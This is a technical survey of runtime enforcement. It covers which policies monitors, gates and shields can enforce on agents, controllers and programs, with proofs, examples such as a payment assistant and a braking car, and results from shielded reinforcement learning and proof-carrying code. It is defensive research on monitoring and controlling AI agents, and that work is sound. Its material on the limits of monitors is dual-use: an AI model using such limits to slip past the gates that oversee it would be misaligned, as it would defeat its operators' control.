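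This method works for renewal properties. A policy is a renewal property if an infinite sequence complies with it exactly when infinitely many of the sequence's finite prefixes comply. The monitor can release the actions it is holding whenever the sequence so far complies. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some non-safety properties, such as this one.

Small changes to the rule can take it out of this class. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the assistant always starts a new payment before confirming the last one: pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, and so on. Every payment is eventually confirmed, so the whole sequence complies. But at every point some payment is still unconfirmed, so the monitor can never release anything.

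Holding actions back also requires the program to carry on as if they had happened. In a passage that Khoury and Hallé quote, Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes impossible. For example, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, see what the program does with it, and then decide that the email should not be sent. The payment example has the same problem if the confirmation must include a reference number that the bank issues after the transfer. The assistant then waits for the number while the monitor waits for the confirmation, so neither can proceed.

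### What the monitor has to compute

Schneider's three conditions do not determine whether a program can carry out the monitor's check. In 2006, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider treated a policy as a set of permitted programs and classified enforcement mechanisms by what they must compute.

A static analysis examines a program before it runs and must always stop and either accept or reject it. To enforce a policy exactly, the analysis must correctly decide whether the policy permits each program. Static analysis can therefore enforce a policy exactly if and only if the policy is decidable.

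An execution monitor can enforce a rule without predicting what a program will do. Suppose a rule forbids sending a message after reading a file, and a program reads a file, performs a long calculation and then sends a message. The program breaks the rule only if the calculation ends. No static analysis can determine for every program whether it breaks the rule, because it would have to decide whether the calculation halts. A monitor lets the program run and stops it if it tries to send.

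If a monitor can enforce a policy, we can confirm that a program violates it by running the program on more and more inputs for more and more steps, and applying the monitor's check to each run. If the program can violate the policy, this search eventually finds a run that the monitor would stop. Otherwise, the search may go on forever.

A monitor can enforce only policies whose violations can be confirmed, and not even all of those, because a gate that answers before each action also needs a decidable check. For example, suppose a policy forbids launching any program that eventually halts. We can confirm a violation by waiting for the program to halt, but by then it has already been launched. To refuse the launch in time, the gate would have to decide whether the program will halt, which no procedure can do in every case.

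### Events that a monitor can only observe

In 2012, *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, added a distinction between controllable and observable actions, which explains the problem with the clock. A monitor can prevent a controllable action, such as a login, by terminating the system, but it can only see an observable action, such as a clock tick.

They compare two rules for a system in which a tick marks each unit of time. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can count the ticks and stop any login that comes too early. The second requires a delivery within three time units of each request, unless the system stops. After a request and three ticks, the system still complies, because the delivery could come next. If a fourth tick comes first, it breaks the rule, and the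 monitor cannot stop it.

Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold:

- every violation shows up in a finite trace that no continuation can repair and that does not end with an action the monitor can only observe;
- a terminating procedure can decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of a permitted one;
- the policy permits the empty trace, so the system does not start in violation.

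The distinction affects how to write the payment cap if the user can also make transfers by hand. No gate on the assistant can enforce a rule that all transfers to a recipient in a day, including the user's, total at most 500, because the user could send 600 alone. A gate can enforce the rule that the assistant never makes a payment that takes the total above 500, provided the gate sees the user's transfers as they happen.

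Khoury and Hallé further divide actions by whether a monitor can block them, insert them, both or neither. They class sending an email as an action that a monitor can block but not insert. A monitor can hold an action back and release it later only if it can both block and insert that action.

### The theorem for irreversible tool calls

Ray applies these ideas to agents whose tool calls are irreversible. The gate must decide on each call before the call takes effect, so its decision cannot depend on what the agent does next. It can allow the action, block it or replace it with another. Its inputs are the trace, the proposed action, and true-or-false answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether an email contains personal data. The theorem assumes that these answers are correct, which a fallible classifier cannot guarantee.

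A gate is transparent in Ray's sense if the trace matches the proposals at every step whenever the sequence of proposals satisfies the policy. A monitor that holds payments back is not transparent in this sense, because the trace falls behind the proposals until the monitor releases the payments.

Ray calls a gate sound if the trace never contains a bad prefix, whatever the system proposes. This definition is too weak for the theorem, which implies that a gate can be sound and transparent only if the policy is a safety property. The rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment is not a safety property, and it has no bad prefixes because a missing confirmation could still come later. A gate that accepted everything would therefore count as sound and transparent for this rule. Ray's proof fails because it relies on a bad prefix in a sequence that has none.

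The proof becomes valid if we also require that, whenever infinitely many actions take effect, the resulting infinite sequence belongs to the policy. This requirement is redundant for safety properties, because every infinite sequence outside a safety property has a bad prefix. The proof below includes the requirement in the definition.

Call a finite trace good if some infinite sequence in the policy begins with it. A finite trace that is not good is a bad prefix, since no continuation lies in the policy. The theorem concerns any policy *P* that permits at least one infinite sequence. A sound and transparent gate for *P* exists exactly when

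- *P* is a safety property, and
- a terminating procedure can decide whether a finite trace is good, using the answers available to the gate.

Suppose first that both conditions hold. We build a gate that records the trace *h* and, when the system proposes an action *a*, runs the procedure on *h* followed by *a*. The gate accepts the action if the longer trace is good and blocks it otherwise.

This gate is sound. The empty trace is good because *P* contains at least one sequence. Each acceptance leads to another good trace, and each block leaves the trace unchanged, so the trace is always good and never contains a bad prefix. If infinitely many actions take effect, the resulting sequence has no bad prefix either. Since *P* is a safety property, that sequence lies in *P*.

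The gate is also transparent. If the system proposes a sequence *w* in *P*, then every finite beginning of *w* is good, because *w* itself is a continuation in *P*. The gate therefore accepts every action in *w*.

For the other direction, suppose that some gate *g* is sound and transparent for *P*. We first show that *g* accepts every action in every good trace. Let *u* be a good trace and let *z* be a sequence in *P* that begins with *u*. If the system proposes *z*, transparency requires *g* to accept all of it, including *u*. The decisions *g* makes on *u* cannot depend on what comes after *u*, so *g* must accept *u* whatever the system does next.

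Suppose *P* were not a safety property. Then some infinite sequence *x* outside *P* would have no bad prefix, so every finite prefix of *x* would be good. If a system proposed *x*, the gate would accept each action in turn, and all of *x* would take effect. This contradicts soundness, so *P* is a safety property.

The gate also provides the procedure for recognising good traces. The procedure submits the actions of a finite trace *u* to *g* in order. It returns "good" if *g* accepts them all, and "not good" as soon as *g* blocks or replaces one. If *u* is good, *g* accepts every action, as shown above. If *u* is not good, *g* cannot accept all of it, because a bad prefix would then take effect. The procedure always stops, because *u* is finite and *g* always returns a decision. This completes the proof.

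Ray shows that a randomised gate cannot enforce a policy outside the safety properties either, if it must be sound and transparent with probability one.

The theorem closely resembles Basin and colleagues' result for a monitor that controls every action, so its central claim does not rest on a recent preprint alone. Their monitor terminates the system when a violation is about to occur, while Ray's gate blocks one action and lets the system continue. Ray also adds queries that the gate can make. For example, no known program recognises personal data without error, but a gate that receives correct answers to queries about personal data can easily enforce a rule against emailing such data to unapproved recipients.

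A trace can fail to be good before the system has broken any rule. Suppose an assistant must send a status message at least once in every three actions, and must send nothing after it enters silent mode. Entering silent mode breaks neither rule by itself, but no infinite sequence that includes this action can satisfy both rules, so the gate has to refuse it. Separate gates for the two rules would let the assistant enter silent mode and would later block everything it proposed.

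### Gates with registers and counters

The theorem covers gates that run any program that always answers. Ray proves a second version for a simpler gate, which resembles the rule languages that people use for agents. This gate is an automaton with a finite number of control states and a fixed number of registers, each storing a piece of data. It also has a separate set of counters for each key, such as each recipient, and all counters start at zero.

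A gate that requires users to log in before they open files can store the logged-in user's name in a register. When someone asks to open a file, the gate compares their name with the stored one. This works for any number of possible users because the gate doesn't need a separate state for each user.

A policy has a sound and transparent gate of this kind exactly when it is a safety property and an automaton of this kind recognises its good traces. The proof is much the same. We build the gate from the automaton by refusing any action that would lead to a bad state. Conversely, adding a rejecting state to the gate and moving to it at the first refusal gives the automaton.

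For the payment cap, the automaton keeps a separate running total for each recipient on each day. The amounts and names in the table are illustrative.

| Proposed transfer | Counter before | Test | Verdict | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple, Monday, 200 | 0 | 200 ≤ 500 | accept | 200 |
| Oak, Monday, 400 | 0 | 400 ≤ 500 | accept | 400 |
| Maple, Monday, 350 | 200 | 550 > 500 | refuse | 200 |
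| Maple, Tuesday, 350 | 0 | 350 ≤ 500 | accept | 350 |

The gate doesn't have to reset the counters at midnight, because the trusted clock marks Tuesday's transfers with the new day, so they use a new pair of recipient and day. The number of counters grows as the assistant pays more recipients on more days, but the gate stores only finitely many at any time.

If a policy uses more powerful counters, a gate can still enforce it step by step, but it can be impossible to decide in general whether the policy ever refuses anything.

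### Why a gate cannot guarantee a later confirmation

The theorem rules out a gate for the policy that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. Suppose the assistant proposes one payment after another forever. After any number of payments the trace is still good, because a confirmation could come next and satisfy the policy for all of them. A transparent gate must therefore accept each payment. But then infinitely many payments take effect and no confirmation ever follows, so the gate is not sound.

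A gate that refused every payment would be sound, but it would also block an assistant that always confirms. Replacing the payment with a different action would interfere with that assistant too. An edit automaton avoids this problem by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, which a gate cannot do if it must accept or reject each action immediately.

Ray illustrates the problem with a single payment followed by no further effects. That example is inconclusive because the trace contains only one action and could still continue with a confirmation. The endless stream of payments avoids this difficulty.

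A designer who wants something similar can choose a different rule, and small changes in wording decide whether a gate can enforce it.

| Rule | Safety property? | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmation eventually follows every payment | no | no |
| One of the three actions after each payment is a confirmation | yes | yes |
| A confirmation follows each payment within an hour | yes | no, because the gate cannot stop the clock |
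| A new confirmation comes before each payment | yes | yes |

Under the three-action rule, the gate allows two other actions after a payment and then accepts only a confirmation. If the assistant never proposes one, the gate refuses everything else and the payment is never confirmed. Schneider described the same limit in electronic commerce, where a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid, but cannot make the seller provide the service.

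If the confirmation is really the user's consent, the last rule in the table is the natural choice. Under that rule, the gate refuses any payment without a new confirmation before it, so nothing irreversible happens while the assistant waits.

### Definitions that compare whole systems

The definitions so far compare a sequence of proposals with the resulting trace. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) compares whole systems instead. It represents a system as a graph in which each arrow is an action that moves the system from one state to another. A policy is a logical formula that the whole system satisfies or violates.

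One practical reason to start from a formula is that the policy writer states only the property, and an algorithm can build the monitor. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, points out that someone who writes a policy as an edit automaton must also work out where the monitor should suppress or insert actions.

A monitor is sound in this framework if every system satisfies the formula once the monitor is attached, provided the formula is satisfiable. It is transparent if attaching it to a system that already satisfies the formula produces a system bisimilar to the original. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other and they remain matched afterwards.

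Bisimilarity is stricter than having the same traces. Suppose one assistant looks up an invoice and can then either pay it or query it. Another decides before the lookup which of the two it will do. Both have the same possible traces, but after the lookup the first still has both options and the second has only one. A monitor that turned the first assistant into the second would preserve every trace but would not be transparent by this definition.

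Formulas about whole systems can also express policies that no single trace violates. Aceto and colleagues give an example with a server, which works in the same way for a payment assistant. The policy is that the assistant is unable to make payments or unable to approve them. Consider three assistants, each of which stops after one action:

| Assistant | Possible first actions | Satisfies the policy? |
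|---|---|---|
| Payer | pay | yes |
| Approver | approve | yes |
| Both | pay or approve | no |

A transparent monitor must let the payer pay and the approver approve. It observes only an assistant's actions, so it cannot distinguish the third assistant from the other two and must let that assistant do either. The third assistant therefore still violates the policy. No monitor can be both sound and transparent for this policy, for much the same reason that Schneider's monitors cannot enforce rules about information flow. By contrast, a gate can enforce the rule that no run contains both a payment and an approval by refusing whichever kind of action comes second.

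Aceto and colleagues also identify a class of formulas that monitors can enforce. These formulas specify what must not happen after given actions, and they can combine such conditions and repeat them indefinitely. An algorithm can turn any formula in the class into a sound and transparent monitor that enforces it only by suppressing actions.

Before building a monitor, the algorithm rewrites the formula so that at most one part applies to any action. Otherwise, joining monitors built for separate parts could miss a violation. Suppose a server must not accept a second request before it has answered the first. One part of the formula describes what happens after an answer, and another forbids the second request. Both parts begin with a request, so a joined monitor could follow the part about answers and fail to detect the second request.

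Transparency based on bisimilarity has a drawback for agents that might misbehave, because it protects only systems that satisfy the whole policy. If an assistant would exceed the payment cap in even one possible run, the definition doesn't limit how much the monitor can interfere with its other runs. Ray's definition protects every compliant sequence of proposals, whatever the assistant might do in other runs.

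Aceto and colleagues address this with an alternative definition, which requires that the monitored system still be able to produce every trace of the original that does not violate the policy. They prove that the monitors their algorithm builds also meet this requirement. This guarantee is more useful for a language-model agent, because its developers can rarely show that it would never propose a forbidden action.

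## Systems in which refusing an action is not safe

Refusing to send an email or make a payment leaves the world as it was, but a moving car keeps moving when its gate refuses an action. The gate therefore needs a fallback action to replace the refused one.

When refusing an action is not safe, totality has an additional condition. A car's gate must answer every proposal and also have at least one acceptable action in every state the car can reach while the gate is working. If the gate runs out of time, it must carry out a fallback prepared beforehand.

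Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, studied this problem for hardware and called such a gate a shield. A circuit must produce an output at every clock tick, so the shield cannot halt the circuit or withhold an output. In one example, a controller sets the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red before green passes from one road to the other. If the farm road has green and the controller then turns both lights green, the shield can keep only the farm road green or turn both lights red.

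A fallback action must be safe now and leave a safe action available at every later step. Finding such an action requires planning ahead.

### Safety games

A shield's designers treat the system and its environment as players in a game. In each round, the environment makes a move, such as a gust of wind, and the system responds with an action. The two moves determine the next state. The system wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does.

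If the game has finitely many states, a program can compute the winning region by elimination:

1. Start with all the states that are not themselves unsafe.
2. Remove every state in which some move by the environment leaves the system without a reply that leads to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

The procedure stops because every round except the last removes at least one state. The environment can force a violation from any removed state, while the system can stay safe forever from any remaining state because it always has a reply that leads to another remaining state. For finite games, it is therefore decidable whether the system can stay safe from a given state.

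The shield accepts an action if it leads to a state in the winning region, and otherwise substitutes one that does. Every state in the region has such an action, so a system that starts there always has one available. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied this method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They proved that the shield always offers an action, and that it refuses an action only if some environment that fits the model could cause a violation afterward, whatever the agent did next.

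### A braking example

Suppose a car moves along a row of cells towards a wall. Before each move, it can lower its speed by 1, hold it or raise it by 1. It then moves as many cells as its new speed. A car at speed *v* that brakes every time moves *v* − 1 cells, then *v* − 2, and so on, so the number of cells it needs to stop is

(*v* − 1) + (*v* − 2) + … + 1 = *v*(*v* − 1)/2.

Constant braking stops the car as soon as possible, so the winning region contains exactly the states with at least *v*(*v* − 1)/2 free cells ahead. The table shows the gate's verdicts for a car at speed 3 with 9 free cells.

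| Action | New speed | Cells used | Cells left | Cells needed to stop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 | accept |
| Hold | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | accept |
| Accelerate | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | refuse |

The gate must refuse to let the car accelerate, although the car would still have five free cells ahead after the move. A gate that checked only whether the next move hits the wall would accept. Even if the car then braked every time, it would be too late:

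| Speed | Cells left | Action | Cells used | Does the next move hit the wall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | accelerate | 4 | no |
| 4 | 5 | brake | 3 | no |
| 3 | 2 | brake | 2 | no |
| 2 | 0 | brake | 1 | yes |

In the last row, holding the speed or accelerating would also hit the wall, so the gate has no safe verdict.

The mistake shows up after three rounds of elimination. The first round removes the state with speed 2 and no cells left, because every action hits the wall. The second removes speed 3 with 2 cells left, because braking leads to the state just removed and the other actions hit the wall. The third removes speed 4 with 5 cells left, because braking leads to the state removed in round two, and holding and accelerating lead to states removed in round one.

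The gate could instead check a fixed number of moves ahead. Four moves, including the acceleration, would be enough to detect this collision, but a faster car would require more.

### The cost of a larger state space

Bloem and colleagues note that solving a safety game takes time proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions between them. But the number of states grows quickly. With speeds from 0 to 10 and distances from 0 to 100, the braking game has 1,111 states. Adding another car with its own speed and distance gives about 1.2 million states, and a third car gives about 1.4 billion.

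Shields with stronger guarantees take more computation to build. Bloem and colleagues also limit how many steps in a row the shield may change the controller's output. Their method takes time exponential in the size of the automaton that represents the rules, because after each error it tracks every state that a correct output could have led to. Their tool still built the traffic-light shield in a fraction of a second because the rules are so small.

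Designers can keep the game small by leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety. Alshiekh and colleagues did this for a hot-water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. Their game omits energy use, which the agent learns about separately, and has 602 states. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Up to 6 litres can therefore enter before the valve may close again, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

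Computing this shield took less than a second, and computing one for a simulated driving task took two seconds. The shielded car never hit a wall while it learned, whereas an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. However, the shield has to stay in place after training because the agent may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield replaces.

### Switching to a backup controller

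Designers who cannot compute the whole winning region can use a simple backup controller that they have verified will keep the system safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states. In the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998, a complex, unverified controller runs the system until its next action might take the system outside that set, and then the backup takes over.

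The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed, so a weak backup makes the gate more restrictive. In the braking example, a backup that brakes on every move is the best possible, and the set of states from which it succeeds is the whole winning region. A gentler backup that brakes only on every other move, starting with the first, would need *v*(*v* − 1) cells to stop, twice as many as full braking. At speed 3 with 8 cells left, holding the speed would leave 5 cells. Full braking would then need only 3, but the gentler backup would need 6, so a gate relying on the gentler backup would have to switch to it immediately.

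### Proofs about physical models

Real cars and trains have continuous speeds and positions. A hybrid system combines such continuous motion with the discrete decisions of a control program. No procedure can decide, for every hybrid system, whether it can reach an unsafe state, because hybrid systems can include counters, tests and loops, which are enough to simulate any computer program. If the unsafe state represents the end of the program, deciding whether the system reaches it would decide whether the program halts, which no procedure can do for every program.

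People can still prove particular systems safe, usually by finding an invariant. This is a condition that holds at the start, excludes every unsafe state, and still holds after each control cycle. Finding one may take human insight, but that happens before the system runs, and the gate then only has to evaluate a formula during operation.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give an example that closely resembles the braking car. A train at position *x* with speed *v* must stop before a point *e*. In each control cycle, which lasts at most *T* seconds, it either accelerates at rate *A* or brakes at rate *B*. The invariant says that the train can stop in time if it brakes now:

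*x* + *v*²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*.

The gate accepts acceleration only if the train could accelerate for a full cycle and then still stop:

*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*.

For example, suppose the train is travelling at 20 m/s, accelerates at 0.5 m/s², brakes at 1 m/s² and has a control cycle of 2 seconds. It needs 200 m to stop, but it may accelerate only if it has at least 261.5 m left. If the remaining distance is between these two figures, the gate refuses acceleration and applies the brakes.

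### When the model is wrong

A safety proof of this kind covers a mathematical model. It applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out. ModelPlex, a method Mitsch and Platzer published in 2016, derives runtime checks from the verified model to test whether the real system still fits that model.

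*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains how the derivation works. The proof establishes a statement of the form

*A* → [*α*\*]*S*,

which means that if *A* holds at the start, *S* holds after any number of repetitions of the cycle *α*. Here *A* is the starting condition, not the acceleration rate. The runtime check must establish that some run of *α* leads from the previous readings to the new ones. ModelPlex uses proof steps to turn this condition into an arithmetic formula that relates the two sets of readings. If the formula is true, the model allows the observed step, so the safety proof covers it.

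ModelPlex checks can trigger a backup as Simplex does, but they come with a proof of correctness and test the system's physical behaviour as well as the controller's decisions.

Detecting that the model is wrong does not always prevent an accident. Suppose wet rails reduce the train's braking from 1 m/s² to 0.75 m/s². After two seconds of braking from 20 m/s, the train is moving at 18.5 m/s instead of the 18 m/s the model predicts, so the check fails. But the train needs 267 m to stop from the point where it began to brake. If it had only 200 m left at that point, it will overrun by 67 m whatever the gate does.

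If the environment does something that the model excludes, the shields that Alshiekh and colleagues build from games may accept any action, because the game then counts as won.

Designers can reduce these risks by including their uncertainty in the model. In another version of the train example, Feng and colleagues assume that a commanded acceleration *u* produces an actual acceleration of *θu* + *φ*, and that the agent does not know *θ* or *φ* exactly. The gate relies only on the weakest braking that fits the current bounds, which is the lower bound on *θ* times *B*, minus the upper bound on *φ*.

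Suppose *B* is 1 m/s², *θ* is at least 0.8 and *φ* is at most 0.1. The gate then assumes braking at 0.7 m/s² and reserves 286 m for stopping from 20 m/s. If measurements raise the bound on *θ* to 0.95 and lower the bound on *φ* to 0.02, it reserves only 215 m. The designers must prove that tighter bounds never cause a state classified as safe to be reclassified as unsafe. Otherwise, a new measurement could leave the gate without an acceptable action. Because the measurements are noisy, the overall guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

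### Shields that allow some risk

If every action carries a small chance of an accident, the winning region is empty and a classical shield cannot accept any action. A shield can instead be designed to keep the probability of a violation below a limit. Much of the work on such shields dates from 2026 and has had little outside scrutiny.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that allowing some risk can make an exact shield impossible. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to various next states with given probabilities. Their proof uses a model with five states. For example, suppose a robot enters room A or room B with equal probability. Each room has a safe route and a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 50%.

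An agent that takes the shortcut in only one room, whether A or B, stays within the limit. An agent that takes it in both rooms always crashes. In any one run, the shield observes what the agent does in one room and has no information about what it would have done in the other. If the shield permits both shortcuts, the agent that takes both crashes every time. If it refuses either shortcut, it interferes with an agent that stays within the limit.

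Heck and colleagues therefore build safe shields that give up some permissiveness, for example by permitting the shortcut only in room A. These shields can add permissions based on earlier runs, but only between runs. If the shield in the example instead granted permission when the robot reached a room, it could permit A's shortcut in runs that reach A and B's in runs that reach B, so every run could end in a crash.

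Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this conflict by making the agent commit, before each step, to how it will divide its remaining risk among the possible next states. The robot can reserve all its risk for room A or all for room B, so both compliant agents can proceed but the third cannot. The preprint proves that the shield is sound, that the agent always has a permitted way to continue, and that the best permitted behaviour earns nearly as much reward as the best safe behaviour.

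This shield also works when the designers do not know the probabilities. They estimate a range for each one from samples, and the shield protects against the worst values in those ranges. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested it in three simulated environments, with two variants of each. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, and set the ranges so that, with 95% confidence, all of them would contain the true values.

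Shields based on estimated ranges met the required safety level wherever they could be built, while shields based on single best estimates often missed it with small and moderate samples. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could guarantee that level. Each evaluation used only 15 runs, averaged over three random seeds, so the case for safety rests mainly on the proof. *ProSh* (2025) does not need an explicit model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of risk, and its theory focuses on environments without randomness.

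*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that starts without any samples and is updated as the agent learns. By default, the shield accepts actions that have an estimated probability of at least 95% of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action meets this threshold, it accepts any action whose estimated probability is within one percentage point of the safest action's. This second rule guarantees that the agent always has an action, but not that the action is safe enough.

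During training, the agent also bypasses the shield on 5% of steps, picking at random from all actions, including those the shield would refuse. Without these exceptions, an overly cautious shield could prevent the agent from collecting the data needed to correct the shield.

Brorholt and colleagues also varied how far ahead the shield checks. In their "crossroads" task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. In "gravity", it visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table gives the probability that the trained agent has an unsafe run, averaged over 100 repetitions.

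| Steps ahead | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: unsafe | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In the crossroads environment, the shield accepted the risky road until its lookahead reached the end. In the gravity environment, 99.2% of runs were unsafe without a shield. Longer lookahead made the agent safer there but eliminated most of its reward.

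In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, 8.3% of runs were unsafe whether the shield looked 25 or 200 steps ahead. The shield mostly relied on its second rule there, because learning how the other aircraft moves takes more data. Even the first rule does not limit the risk of a whole run to 5%, because it applies the limit separately in each state, without counting the risk the agent has already taken.

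## How certificates of acceptance are built and checked

A shield computes which actions are safe. A gate can do much less work if whoever proposes an action must also supply evidence that it meets the acceptance conditions, because the gate then only has to check that evidence.

Checking a certificate is often far easier than finding one. Discovering that 8,051 is not prime takes some searching, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. Wrong factors would give the wrong product, so it doesn't matter who found them or how.

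With a gate, the proposer may search for a certificate by any method and for any length of time, and the search may fail. The checker, which tests the certificate, has to stop on every input, including malformed and malicious ones. It should also be short, because the guarantee depends on the checker and not on the search.

### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code applies this idea to programs from untrusted sources. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used it to let users add their own code to an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine. In 1997, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the theorems behind the method. It has four steps:

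1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. It contains rules of proof, the conditions that hold whenever the kernel calls the user's code, and a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement called its proof obligation. If the obligation is true, the program never performs a forbidden operation.
2. The program's author runs this procedure on the program and proves the resulting obligation.
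3. The author sends the kernel the program and the proof together.
4. The kernel computes the obligation again from the program it received and checks that the proof establishes it. If so, the kernel can run the program any number of times without further checks.

In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each user has two words of memory, a tag and a data word. The user's code may read both words but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The short program in the table below follows this policy. The procedure starts at the last line and works upwards, collecting what must be true before each line runs.

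| Line | Instruction | What must be true just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the tag | The tag is readable and, if it is not zero, the data word is writable |
| 2 | If the tag is zero, go to line 4 | If the tag is not zero, the data word is writable |
| 3 | Write the data word | The data word is writable |
| 4 | Return | Nothing |

The obligation is the statement in the top row. The policy guarantees both parts of it, so the proof takes only a few steps.

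If an attacker deletes line 2 so that the program always writes the data word, the obligation becomes "the tag is readable and the data word is writable". The old proof does not establish this, and no other proof can if the rules are sound, because the policy does not guarantee that the data word is writable when the tag is zero. The kernel detects the change only because it computes the obligation itself. If it accepted the sender's version, the attacker could attach the old obligation and proof to the altered program.

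An attacker can still make changes that leave the proof valid for the new obligation. The altered program is then also safe, so the kernel needs no signature from a trusted author.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that the kernel runs on each incoming network packet to decide whether to pass it to an application. They wrote several filters by hand in assembly language and generated all the proofs automatically. Each filter's proof was checked once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The proofs made the files larger. The part of the encoding that grows with the number of different proof rules used took up a third of the file, though Lee (1996) expected its share to be much smaller for longer proofs.

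Once accepted, the filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent filters in a standard interpreted language that checks memory accesses at run time. For one filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking its proof after about 1,200 packets.

These filters had no loops. For a program with loops, the author must also supply an invariant for each loop, like the one for the train, and the kernel only has to check these invariants. Necula identifies finding them as the main difficulty in the general case.

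For a related policy about memory and data types, Necula proves that a program with a valid proof reads only valid memory if it starts in a state that meets the published conditions. If the program then stops, its final state also meets the policy's conditions for that state. A packet filter with a valid safety proof may still select the wrong packets, because the policy covers only safety.

The trusted base includes the policy, the procedure that computes obligations, the proof checker and the assumption that the real processor behaves as the policy models it. Any of these can be wrong. For example, researchers found an unsound rule in SpecialJ, a later proof-carrying code system. A checker that relies on an unsound rule can accept unsafe programs.

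*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003) describes an attempt to build the smallest checker that is still useful for a real application. Related work took the procedure that computes obligations out of the trusted base by reasoning about the machine code directly. This reduced the trusted base to fewer than 2,700 lines, 803 of them in the proof checker.

### Proof-carrying authorization

*Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) applied the same method to permissions. Researchers now usually call this proof-carrying authorization, because the proof shows what someone is allowed to do rather than who they are.

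In one example, Alice asks Bob's file server for permission to read a file called foo. Bob allows Alice to read it, but the request is digitally signed, and he does not know whose key signed it. He trusts Charlie to certify which key belongs to whom. Bob's policy therefore contains three assumptions: Charlie is a trusted certifier, *K*c is Charlie's key, and a request from Alice is enough to allow reading foo.

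Alice sends a request to read foo, signed with her key *K*a, and a statement that *K*a is Alice's key, signed with *K*c. She also sends a proof, which Bob's checker follows step by step:

1. Both signatures are valid.
2. *K*c is Charlie's key, so Charlie has stated that *K*a is Alice's key.
3. Bob trusts Charlie about keys, so *K*a is Alice's key.
4. *K*a signed the request, so the request comes from Alice.
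5. Alice's request is enough, so Bob grants it.

In the notation that the checker reads, the statement to prove takes 84 words and the proof takes 123.

Appel and Felten used a higher-order logic, in which statements can refer to all statements or all properties of a certain kind. Users can then define their own forms of delegation, group membership or expiry, and prove the rules for using them from the basic logic, so Bob doesn't have to trust any new rules. But this logic is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine for every statement whether it has a proof.

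An earlier system, Taos, implemented only a decidable part of its logic so that the server could decide each request by itself. Appel and Felten kept the full logic and made the requester find the proof. Checking remains decidable because a proof has finitely many steps, and the checker can test them one at a time, since each step specifies the rule it uses and the statements to which the rule applies. The basic rules took 46 lines, plus about a dozen for arithmetic, and the checking algorithm took 1,540 lines of code.

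Finding a proof is usually manageable too because, as Appel and Felten point out, people who request access normally have a good idea of why they are entitled to it.

A valid proof shows that the request follows from Bob's policy and the signed statements. Bob still has to trust that Charlie certifies keys correctly and that nobody has stolen a key. If a signed statement has an expiry time, Bob must also trust his own clock. An issuer can withdraw statements early by publishing a short-lived signed list of withdrawn statements. A proof then has to show that the statement it uses is not on the current list.

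### What certificates can confirm

Both systems fit a general definition from *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026). This is another recent preprint with little outside scrutiny, but the result below restates a standard fact about computation.

A rulebook *R* is a finite text that describes a set of programs, such as those that a gate may admit. It is checkable if there is a procedure *V*, the verifier, that stops on every input and satisfies

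*p* is in the set ⇔ *V*(*R*, *p*, *c*) = 1 for some finite certificate *c*.

Pérez-Acle uses "opening the safe" to mean performing a forbidden operation. A certificate that a program opens the safe can be the number of steps the program takes to open it. The verifier runs the program for that many steps and checks whether the safe is open.

Checkable rulebooks describe exactly the confirmable sets. A set is confirmable if some search eventually confirms every "yes" case and never confirms a "no" case.

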